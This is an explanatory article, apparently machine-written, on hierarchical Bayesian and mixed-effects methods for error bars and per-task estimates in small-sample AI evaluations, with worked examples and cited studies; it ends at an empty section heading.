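# Hierarchical Bayesian and mixed-effects models for small-sample AI evaluation results

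## What evaluation data look like when tasks are few and runs are expensive

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Older evaluations ask a language model hundreds or thousands of short questions and report the share of correct answers. Agent evaluations give the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a job that can take hours, like repairing a large program or breaking into a simulated company network. These jobs are expensive to write and run, so an evaluation often produces only a few dozen passes and failures.

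Hierarchical statistical models, also called multilevel models, are used for data that come in groups, such as pupils within schools. They estimate each group partly from its own data and partly from the other groups, which helps most when each group is small. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) adapted these methods to AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

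In this invented example, an AI model attempts five tasks five times each, and a grader marks each run as a pass (1) or a fail (0).

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

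The tasks differ in difficulty, but the AI model failed task B once and passed task C once, so its result on the same task can vary between runs. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe this by giving each task a fixed but unknown success probability, specific to the agent under test. Each run is then like a toss of a coin with that bias. Four passes in five runs give only an estimate of the success probability for task B, and a true value of 0.6 or 0.95 could easily have produced the same result.

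Run-to-run noise of this kind is large. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair tasks. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. Setting the AI model's sampling temperature to zero, which should remove most of the deliberate randomness from its output, did not eliminate this variation. Small differences in the first few percent of the text grew into different solution strategies. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) covers five runs of each of 432 combinations of task and agent configuration, and attributes about 54% of the variance in scores to run-to-run noise.

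### Nested and crossed factors

Runs are nested in tasks, meaning that each run belongs to one task and run 3 of task A has no special connection with run 3 of task B. Tasks can be nested in domains in the same way. If A, B and D tested web security while C and E tested cryptography, each task would belong to only one domain. Other papers use different terms for the same nested structure. Luettgau and colleagues use four levels, with repeats nested in items, items in subdomains and subdomains in domains. Milletarì and Kundu nest samples in instances and instances in scenarios, where a scenario is a set of tools and a starting state that imitate a setting such as retail or healthcare.

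AI models are usually crossed with tasks, meaning that different models attempt the same tasks. If one model fails task E, another will probably do badly on it too. An analyst who treats the data as nested, as though each model had its own set of tasks, loses this information about shared difficulty. AISI has published a fully crossed example, in which seven AI models released over eighteen months all attacked the same two simulated networks.

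Crossing can involve more than two factors. An agent is an AI model plus a scaffold, the software that feeds it instructions and carries out its commands, and one scaffold can serve many AI models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows that a leaderboard can rank complete agents reliably but rank the AI models inside them unreliably, because each AI model was tested with too few scaffolds. Where scaffolds are the main source of uncertainty, even adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the AI model ranking by at most 0.097.

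### Why the samples stay small

Good tasks take expert labour. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a test of contract reading with 510 labelled documents. It needed law students and experienced attorneys and cost an estimated $2 million. FrontierMath took more than 60 mathematicians and has around 300 problems in 23 categories. Some categories have fewer than three problems, so scores by category rest on very small samples.

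Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range (a simulated network for an AI model to attack), is a more extreme case. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. It still counts as only one task in a statistical analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

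Runs also take time and money. The median successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. Luettgau and colleagues put the price of a single task in some benchmarks at hundreds of dollars in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. Cutting runs short would save money but change what is measured, because performance can depend on the token budget. On its two earlier ranges, AISI saw gains of up to 59% when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. A few hundred dollars is still little compared with five months of building, so evaluators can add a dozen runs on Zero Energy but cannot afford to build a dozen more ranges like it. This imbalance is common in agent evaluations.

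Short testing periods can also limit the number of runs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, surveyed how long AI companies give outside testers before a release. Some gave no access, some gave less than a week, and some gave more than 20 business days. AISI and the testing firm Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November 2026, but twelve runs of median length would have taken more than seven days if done one after another.

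Short tasks allow bigger samples, but the samples can still be small within a difficulty level. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI gave each AI model five attempts at each of 70 cybersecurity tasks, or 350 runs per model. The four difficulty levels contain 18, 25, 19 and 8 tasks, so any statement about expert-level skill rests on eight tasks. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a cyber range with a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It treated its range results as weaker evidence because it had so few ranges.

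AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), joined it that month to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, against 6 and 7 of 10 for the strongest models. The gap between 6 and 7 is weak evidence of a difference in ability, and the gap between 1 and 6 is stronger evidence, but only about performance on one network. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider interval for overall cyber ability than the other models because Kimi K3's estimate came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

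### The simple average and its standard error

The usual summary of the invented table is the simple average: 10 successes in 25 runs, or 40%. Its standard error is the standard deviation that this average would show if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times. For pass-or-fail results the textbook formula, with p the observed share and n the number of results, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.4 × 0.6/25) ≈ 0.098,

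or 9.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives the customary 95% confidence interval, here from about 21% to 59%.

That calculation assumes 25 independent results, which would be right if each run had used its own freshly chosen task. In the table, anyone who has seen four runs of task D fail can predict the fifth with high confidence, so the fifth run adds little information about how the AI model would do on other tasks. If all runs of a task always agreed, the evaluation would contain only five independent results, and the formula with n = 5 gives a standard error of about 22 points.

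### Miller's proposal

Evan Miller of Anthropic addressed this problem in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the starting point for most later work on the subject. At the time, AI companies commonly printed the highest score in bold and gave no measure of uncertainty. This practice has changed slowly. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and criticizes the many error bars now published without a label for what they represent.

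Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score is then an estimate of an underlying skill, so it should have a standard error. When questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, the groups rather than the individual questions are the independent draws, so the analyst should use a clustered standard error.

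We can apply the method to the invented table by treating each task as a cluster. At the overall rate of 40%, each task would have 2 successes in 5. The actual counts differ from 2 by 3, 2, −1, −2 and −2, and the squares of these differences add up to 22. The standard error is the square root of 22 divided by the 25 runs, or about 19 percentage points. This is nearly twice the textbook figure, and it gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 77%. Miller calls the method a kind of sliding scale between full independence and perfect agreement within clusters, and this table is close to the perfect-agreement end.

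The same effect appears in real benchmarks, but its size varies. Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

For repeated runs, Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent, and advises averaging the runs of each question first, then computing the standard error across those averages. For the invented table that gives 21 points rather than 19, because it divides by four where the clustered formula in effect divides by five. With 588 clusters the difference would be negligible.

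More runs per question reduce the noise, but with diminishing returns. If question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per question instead of one cut the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

For crossed data, Miller recommends a paired comparison, in which the evaluator subtracts one AI model's score from the other's on each question and computes the standard error of the mean difference. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. Pairing adds no cost because it uses runs the evaluator has already paid for.

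All of these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve. Five tasks are not many, and Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that intervals based on the theorem are usually too narrow in small samples. Clustering also changes only the error bar, so the estimate for task A remains 100%, based on only five runs.

### The vocabulary of statistical models

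To do better, an analyst writes equations for how the results arise. Probabilities are awkward in such equations because they must stay between 0 and 1, and adding 0.3 to a success rate of 0.8 gives an impossible 1.1. Most statistical models for pass-or-fail data therefore use the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of success. If the probability of success is p, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the logit is log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, while 0.8 and 0.2 have logits of about 1.39 and −1.39. Adding 1 to the logit raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%. CAISI plots cyber capability on a log-odds scale, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task.

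A regression models the logit as a sum of effects, such as a baseline plus an amount for a larger token budget. The analyst estimates each fixed effect separately, without assuming it is related to the others. If each of the five tasks has a fixed effect, the analyst must estimate five unrelated numbers, three of them infinite because a share of 0% or 100% has no finite logit. With random effects, the analyst assumes that the task effects all come from one shared distribution, typically a bell curve, and estimates its centre and spread along with the effects. A mixed-effects model contains both fixed and random effects. Evaluators commonly use fixed effects for the AI models, which they want to compare individually, and random effects for the tasks, which represent others of their type. For pass-or-fail outcomes, this kind of model is called a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM).

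Bayesian analysis adds a prior, a probability distribution for how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before seeing the data. Weighting the prior by how well each value predicts the data gives the posterior, the updated distribution. For task A alone, if the prior makes every success probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, five passes in five runs give a posterior concentrated at high values, with an average of 6/7, or about 86%.

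A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior. For task A, cutting 2.5% of the posterior off each end leaves a range from 54% to 99.6%. The narrowest range that holds 95%, called the highest posterior density interval (HPDI), runs from 61% to 100%. The textbook standard error for the same five passes is zero.

As Bowyer and colleagues explain, a 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior and the data. A 95% confidence interval is instead produced by a procedure whose intervals should contain the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations. The proportion that actually contain it is the procedure's coverage, which researchers can also compute for credible intervals. Because the true success rate is unknown in a real evaluation, they measure coverage by simulating thousands of evaluations with a success rate they choose and counting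 how often the interval contains it.

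## Performance on these tasks, or on tasks like them

The 40% score on the five invented tasks estimates how often the AI model would succeed if it attempted those tasks repeatedly. It also estimates how often the model would succeed on other tasks of the same kind, but with much less certainty.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. The document is also known as NIST AI 800-3, after the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that houses CAISI.

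NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, plots benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy for AI models tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the choice of questions. Two AI models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no run-to-run noise. On 100 true-or-false questions, AI model A always gets the same 50 right and AI model B always gets the same 52 right. B is certainly better on these 100 questions, but its lead of 2 could easily disappear on another set. If an AI model answers half of all such questions correctly, its score on 100 randomly chosen ones has a standard deviation of 5.

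### Which accuracy an evaluator needs

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) recommends the fixed tasks as the target when someone reports a score on a published benchmark, compares two AI models on the same problems, or audits a fixed collection. In these cases, a repeat of the evaluation would use the same tasks, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise. When the tasks stand in for a wider population, Ye recommends that population as the target.

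Wang sees fewer uses for benchmark accuracy. It suits a driving theory test with public questions, or a few famous open problems that matter in themselves. In most evaluations, people care about the ability the score is meant to measure, so Wang wants the error bar to include uncertainty from the choice of questions, even when two AI models answer the same ones. Wang seems right about most comparisons, since few people care which AI model does better on 100 particular questions unless the result is evidence of broader ability.

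Evaluators have not settled on one practice. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes lm-eval, a program for running benchmarks that computes a bootstrap standard error by default. A bootstrap recalculates the score on many question sets, each drawn at random from the original questions with repeats allowed. This simulates choosing new questions, so the standard error applies to generalized accuracy.

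MathArena, a platform for testing AI models on mathematics, checks whether its intervals cover a model's true average on the benchmark's own questions. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the check keeps those questions fixed, simulates 1,000 new evaluations with four runs per question, and counts how often the interval contains that average. Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents, also based its published intervals on run-to-run noise alone. Wang calls this incorrect. The intervals are defensible for those particular tasks, but a reader who applies them to command-line work in general will be overconfident.

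### Deriving the two error bars

Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of the average score for an AI model that attempts M tasks, N times each, and has success probability pᵢ on task i.

The first step holds the tasks fixed. One run of task i is a coin toss with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging N independent runs divides that by N. The overall score averages M of these task results, so its variance is the sum of the M terms pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, divided by M². If w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks, called the mean within-task variance, the result is

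variance for benchmark accuracy = w/(MN).

The second step lets the tasks change. Even an evaluator who knew every pᵢ exactly would get a different average from a different set of M tasks. If the tasks are independent draws from a population in which the success probabilities have variance τ², the between-task variance, this adds τ²/M. By the law of total variance the two parts simply add up:

variance for generalized accuracy = τ²/M + w/(MN) = (τ² + w/N)/M.

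As an example, take a between-task variance of 0.15 and a mean within-task variance of 0.10. They add up to 0.25, the variance of a fair coin toss, so the AI model succeeds half the time overall. With ten tasks and five runs of each, the standard error for generalized accuracy is

√((0.15 + 0.10/5)/10) = √0.017 ≈ 0.130,

and for benchmark accuracy it is

√(0.10/50) = √0.002 ≈ 0.045.

An analyst who treated the 50 runs as independent would get a standard error of √(0.25/50) ≈ 0.071, which is too small for estimating performance across the population of tasks and too large for estimating performance on these ten tasks.

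| Design | Total runs | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error if all runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 5 runs each | 50 | 0.130 | 0.045 | 0.071 |
| 10 tasks, 50 runs each | 500 | 0.123 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.071 |

The five invented tasks show the same pattern. The textbook formula gave a standard error of 9.8 percentage points, and the calculation over task averages gave 21. For benchmark accuracy, only tasks B and C contribute to the standard error, because the other three had the same result on every run. The usual estimate of within-task variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.2 for both B and C, so the average over all five tasks is 0.08. The standard error is √(0.08/25), or 5.7 points. This figure is rough, because an AI model that fails a task in all five runs might still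 solve it sometimes.

Ye describes the extreme case, in which an AI model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half. Its score is 50% in every repeat, so benchmark accuracy has no sampling noise, but a formula that assumes independent runs still produces an error bar.

Real benchmarks can come fairly close to this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 AI models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. On average, an AI model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Intervals that pooled all the runs were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed 99. After allowing for the choice of problems, the researchers could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard at the 95% level.

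### More runs or more tasks

More runs cannot replace more tasks, because N divides only the within-task part of the variance. In the table, 450 extra runs on the same ten tasks reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy only from 0.130 to 0.123, and infinitely many runs would reduce it to √(0.15/10), or 0.122. Spreading the original 50 runs over 50 tasks reduces it to 0.071.

Milletarì and Kundu demonstrate the mistake on simulated data, with 20 tasks whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 runs per task, the standard error for the population is 0.073, while pooling all 400 runs gives 0.025. The pooled standard error keeps shrinking as they add runs, up to 100 per task, although the evaluation still covers only 20 tasks.

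Compared with a single run per task, unlimited runs can reduce the variance of the score by a factor of at most 1 + w/τ², where w/τ² is the ratio of the two variances. Zhou and colleagues estimated this limit for each AI model. The median was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14%, or by 23% in the most favourable case. They used a sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes a model's answers fairly consistent. Repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures or with more tasks of middling difficulty.

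Extra runs can still be the best use of a budget, because tasks are often far more expensive. If each task costs c_task to create and each run costs c_run, the number of runs per task that gives the smallest variance for the money is

N = √((w/τ²) × (c_task/c_run)).

With the variances in the example, the best number of runs per task is about 8 if a task costs as much as 100 runs, and about 26 if it costs as much as 1,000. The exact number matters little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, on their data, using 5 runs instead of the ideal 16 widens the interval by only 1.3%.

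Repetition helps more when the evaluator is estimating the difference between two AI models. In a paired comparison, the relevant between-task variance is that of the difference in their success probabilities, which is small if the same tasks are hard for both. Suppose a second AI model has the same variances as the first, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks. The between-task variance of the difference is then 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.03, while the within-task variances add up to 0.20. With ten tasks, going from 5 to 50 runs per task reduces the standard error of the difference by 30%, from 0.084 to 0.058, compared with about 5% for a single AI model's score.

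Wang found this pattern across many benchmarks. When two AI models were compared on the mathematics test MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from run-to-run noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the main source of error was run-to-run noise at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of questions at 0.2. An evaluator planning a comparison therefore needs a small pilot with repeated runs before deciding how to allocate the rest of the budget.

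### The error bar does not need a hierarchical model

An analyst can compute the standard error for generalized accuracy without estimating τ² and w separately. Observed success shares vary across tasks because the tasks differ in difficulty, which contributes τ², and because each share is based on only N runs, which contributes w/N. The sample variance of these shares therefore estimates τ² + w/N directly, and dividing it by M gives the formula above.

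Miller's advice to average the runs of each question first amounts to this. A standard error computed over task averages is already a standard error for generalized accuracy, even though the method has no random effects or prior. It also works with one run per task, where it is almost identical to the textbook formula, as in the last row of the table. But an error bar for benchmark accuracy requires an estimate of w, which takes at least two runs of some tasks.

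So the need to account for a wider population of tasks does not by itself justify fitting a hierarchical model. The model must have another benefit, such as better estimates for individual tasks or, as NIST reports for GLMMs, narrower intervals that depend on more assumptions.

### Are the tasks a random sample?

Everything said so far about generalized accuracy assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from a population. Milletarì and Kundu call this "a modeling assumption, not a guarantee", and evaluators seldom choose tasks that way.

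*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used it alone. Targeted sampling, in which the benchmark's creators map out a space of possible tasks and pick from it strategically, was used at least partly in 55.2%. Another common method was to keep every item that met some rule. In 12.3% of cases, the creators took whatever data were easy to get, and in a further 27.0% they did so for part of the benchmark.

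When questions are selected deliberately, the score can be a biased estimate of performance on similar tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict performance on problems with large numbers. Extra runs or extra questions from the same exam cannot correct this bias, and the standard error does not include it.

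Selection can also make the standard error too large or too small. Suppose an evaluator includes a set number of easy, medium and hard tasks (AISI's 70 cybersecurity tasks, for example, cover four difficulty levels). A repeat of the evaluation would have the same mix, so differences between levels would not add noise. If 0.10 of the between-task variance of 0.15 lay between levels, the standard error for ten tasks with five runs each would be √((0.05 + 0.02)/10), or 0.084 instead of 0.130. The smaller figure is correct only if the tasks within each level are random draws and the population contains the levels in the same proportions.

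When tasks resemble each other, for example because they share a source, the textbook standard error can be too small. In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, Berk and Freedman (2001) simulated 100 decisions by a probation officer, each influenced by one of the previous four cases. The correlation between neighbouring decisions was only about 0.12, which can be hard to notice, yet the correct standard error was around 60% larger than the textbook one. Someone who writes each new task with the last few in mind could create the same problem.

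### What the population could be

Berk and Freedman worked on criminal justice, where researchers often analyse whatever records they can get. They give the example of a survey of the women living in one shelter for victims of domestic abuse. The researcher can treat those women as the whole population and say nothing about anyone else. A second option is to name a real population, such as the residents of all shelters in the area over the past year, and assume that the women surveyed are a random sample of it. A third is to imagine a population of all the residents that the same social processes might have produced.

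In AI evaluation, benchmark accuracy is an example of the first approach, with the tasks in hand as the population. Zhou and colleagues come close to the second. They took the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode and later dropped one. They note that the nearest real population is the free problems released in that period, and that they had nearly all of these. They therefore call the wider population an idealisation and report both kinds of interval. Miller's hypothetical population of questions is an example of the third approach.

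Berk and Freedman say of the third approach that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". This is a strong objection to reading the error bar literally. If nobody can say which tasks belong to the population, there is no way to check whether a 95% interval contains the population's average 95% of the time. But leaving out the between-task variance is worse if the evaluator then makes claims about ability in general, because the error bar implies that the choice of tasks made no difference. The wider interval is still useful as an estimate of how much the score would move if someone replaced these tasks with others that varied as much and came from the same kind of process.

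Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020) take a stricter position in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?* They argue that researchers who have neither a random sample nor a workable correction for how they selected their data should describe the data and leave out standard errors and p-values. Such researchers can still argue that their findings apply more widely, but they have to base the argument on knowledge of the subject. For example, an AI evaluator might argue that a simulated network uses the same software and defences as most company networks.

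Unlike the shelter researcher, AI evaluators can run the same AI model on the same task many times, and its output varies randomly between runs. Benchmark accuracy therefore has a meaningful error bar even if the evaluators don't generalize to a wider population, provided the runs are independent. Zhou and colleagues warn that the runs may not be independent if the company serving the model reuses stored answers or changes the system during the test.

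For some evaluations, we can compute an error bar for benchmark accuracy but not for performance on similar tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, which is good evidence about its performance on that network. But we can't use those runs to estimate how much success varies between networks, because a sample variance over tasks requires at least two tasks.

Evaluators can also create a real population by listing tasks and drawing from the list at random. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling, or random sampling within categories, and note that a small, well-designed set can be more informative than a larger one. When the sample is a large part of a finite population, the standard error is smaller because, as Hirschauer and colleagues explain, the sampling variance is multiplied by 1 minus the fraction sampled.

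Suppose the ten tasks in the example were a random half of a bank of 20. The between-task part of the variance falls from 0.015 to 0.0075, while the run-to-run part stays at 0.002. The standard error for the whole bank is √0.0095, or about 0.097, compared with 0.130 for an unlimited population. If the evaluator ran all 20 tasks, the between-task part would be zero, and generalized accuracy for that bank would be the same as benchmark accuracy.

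## Partial pooling: how a hierarchical model changes an estimate

A hierarchical model may help evaluators estimate success rates on individual tasks, but they do not need one to get an error bar for performance on similar tasks.

### Three kinds of pooling

With no pooling, an analyst estimates each task from its own runs alone, which gives 100%, 80%, 20%, 0% and 0% for the five invented tasks. With complete pooling, the analyst assumes every task has the same success probability and estimates each one at the overall average of 40%. No pooling gives very noisy estimates when each task has few runs, and complete pooling is plainly wrong about tasks A and D.

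Partial pooling uses random effects for the tasks, so each task's estimate combines that task's own results with the distribution that all the tasks share. This moves the estimate toward the shared mean, an effect called shrinkage. Luettgau and colleagues call statistical models "flat" if they don't share information between groups in this way.

A case study from Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian statistical models, treats complete pooling and no pooling as extreme cases of partial pooling. If the shared distribution has zero variance, all tasks are the same and pooling is complete. If its variance is infinite, the other tasks provide no information about any one task, so there is no pooling. A hierarchical model estimates the variance from the data, and that estimate determines how much the model pools.

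### The shrinkage weight

The simplest version assumes that each group's average equals its true value plus normally distributed noise, and that the true values also follow a normal distribution. The partially pooled estimate is then a weighted average,

estimate = ω × (the group's own average) + (1 − ω) × (the shared mean),

with the weight

ω = between-group variance / (between-group variance + sampling variance).

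The sampling variance measures how far a group's average typically falls from its true value because of limited data. For a task with N runs, it is about w/N, where w is the mean within-task variance. In the earlier example, with a between-task variance of 0.15 and a within-task variance of 0.10, five runs per task give a weight of 0.15/(0.15 + 0.02), or 0.88. A single run per task gives a weight of 0.60, so the estimates move much further toward the mean.

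We can derive this weight by looking at the errors. A group's own average is unbiased, and its expected squared error is the sampling variance, V. Shrinkage reduces the noise part of the error to ω²V, but it adds a bias. For a group whose true value is a distance d from the shared mean, the squared bias is (1 − ω)²d². Averaged over all groups, d² is the between-group variance τ², so the average squared error is

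ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ².

The weight above minimizes this sum, and the minimum is ωV. Shrinkage therefore reduces the average squared error by 12% when the weight is 0.88, and would reduce it by 80% if the weight were 0.2.

For pass-or-fail results, analysts often replace the normal distribution of true values with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. If a task has k passes in n runs, the estimate becomes

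(k + cm)/(n + c),

where m is the shared mean and c is the strength of pooling. This is the success rate the task would have after c extra imaginary runs, with a share m of them passing. The flat prior that gave 6/7 for task A corresponds to m = 0.5 and c = 2.

The two formulas give a task's own results the same weight. In the second, that weight is n/(n + c), and for a beta distribution c equals w/τ², the ratio of within-task to between-task variance. The same ratio limits how much repeated runs can improve an overall score. When runs of the same task usually agree, c is small, so repeated runs and pooling both help little.

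### Shrinkage in the five-task table

The table below applies the second formula to the five tasks, with the shared mean set to the observed 40%.

| Task | Passes | No pooling | c = 0.12 | c = 2 | c = 20 | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 99% | 83% | 52% | 40% |
| B | 4 of 5 | 80% | 79% | 69% | 48% | 40% |
| C | 1 of 5 | 20% | 20% | 26% | 36% | 40% |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0% | 1% | 11% | 32% | 40% |
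| E | 0 of 5 | 0% | 1% | 11% | 32% | 40% |
| Mean of the five | 10 of 25 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The estimate for task A depends heavily on c, but the overall mean is 40% in every column. Each task has five runs, so all the estimates move toward the mean by the same proportion, and the upward and downward movements cancel. An evaluator who only wants the overall score from balanced data like these gains nothing from pooling. The overall mean can change when some groups have many more results than others, as they do in one HiBayES example.

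The first of the pooled columns uses a value of c estimated from the data. The analyst works out how much the observed shares should vary for a given c, then finds the value that matches how much they do vary. This is called the method of moments. If the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, the variance of the observed shares is

(m(1 − m)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)/(c + 1)).

The intraclass correlation, 1/(c + 1), is the proportion of the total variance that lies between tasks. The five observed shares have a sample variance of 0.22, and m(1 − m)/n is 0.24/5, or 0.048. Solving for c gives about 0.12, so the intraclass correlation is about 0.90. Each task's own result then has a weight of 98%, so there is almost no shrinkage.

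Five tasks allow only a rough estimate. If the analyst instead divides the estimated within-task variance of 0.08 by the estimated between-task variance of 0.204, c is 0.39 and the weight is 93%. Both calculations show that these tasks differ too much for one task's results to help much in estimating another's. A value of 20 for c would need support from outside this table, such as a strong prior.

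For the 99 programming problems that Zhou and colleagues ran repeatedly, the median ratio of within-task to between-task variance was 0.34. At that ratio, a problem's own results would get a weight of 94% after five runs and 75% after only one. HiBayES claims that partial pooling gives stable estimates from small samples, but the benefit for single tasks will often be small. Pooling should help more when groups resemble each other and have noisy averages, such as topics with ten questions each.

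### The James–Stein result

Shrinkage can reduce the total error even if the groups do not come from a shared distribution. *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein, 1961) considers k unknown means, each measured once with normal noise of variance 1. The obvious method is to use each measurement as the estimate of its own mean, which gives an expected total squared error of k.

James and Stein instead multiplied every measurement by 1 − (k − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared measurements, which moves them all toward zero. They proved that with three or more means, this gives a lower expected total squared error than using the measurements unchanged, whatever the true means are. If all the true means are zero, the expected total is 2 instead of k. With one or two means, no method can improve on the unchanged measurements whatever the true means are.

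The result is easier to understand given that noisy measurements are more spread out than the true means. The expected square of a measurement is the square of its true mean plus 1, so the sum S exceeds the sum of the squared true means by k on average. Moving the measurements toward zero corrects for this. Moving them toward any other guess fixed in advance also works, and a better guess gives a larger gain.

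The size of the gain still depends on how similar the groups are. If 18 means are each one noise standard deviation away from the guess, the formula guarantees at least a 42% reduction in total squared error. If they are each three standard deviations away, the guaranteed reduction is only 8%.

If the true means come from a normal distribution with variance τ², partial pooling gives the shared mean a weight of 1/(1 + τ²). *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) explains that (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of this weight, so the James–Stein method is partial pooling with the weight estimated from the data. Estimating the shared distribution from the same data and then using it as a prior is called empirical Bayes. A fully Bayesian analysis also puts a prior on the distribution's mean and variance, to allow for uncertainty about them.

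### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. They used each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that ended in a hit) over his first 45 at-bats to predict his average for the rest of the season. They shrank each average toward the mean of all 18, which changes k − 2 to k − 3 in the formula, so the method needs at least four groups.

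The estimated weight on a player's own results was 0.21. Shrinkage lowered Roberto Clemente's early-season average of .400 to an estimate of .290 and raised Max Alvis's from .156 to .239. On a scale that gives the averages roughly equal noise, the total squared error was 17.56 without pooling and 5.01 with shrinkage. Shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

Complete pooling, which predicts the same average for every player, would have given a total squared error of about 5.7, calculated from the figures in their table. Most of the improvement from partial pooling therefore came from moving the estimates toward the group average. Keeping some of the differences that players showed over 45 at-bats added little.

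Major-league baseball players are much more alike than the tasks in a typical agent evaluation. The 18 players' averages over the rest of the season ranged from .200 to .346, whereas an AI model's success rates can range from 0 to 1 across tasks. A weight of 0.21 on 45 at-bats corresponds to a c of about 170, compared with 0.12 in the invented table. Shrinkage worked very well on the baseball data, but an evaluator should not expect as large a gain from a few dissimilar tasks.

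Data from even 18 players are too few to estimate the strength of pooling precisely. When Stan's case study fits a beta distribution to the same data, the 80% credible interval for c runs from about 25 to 210. Across that range, the weight on a player's own at-bats falls from almost twice the weight on the shared mean to about a fifth of it. The estimates also depend on the shape of the shared distribution. Clemente's is .32 with the beta distribution and .29 with a normal distribution on the logit scale.

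### Which groups lose

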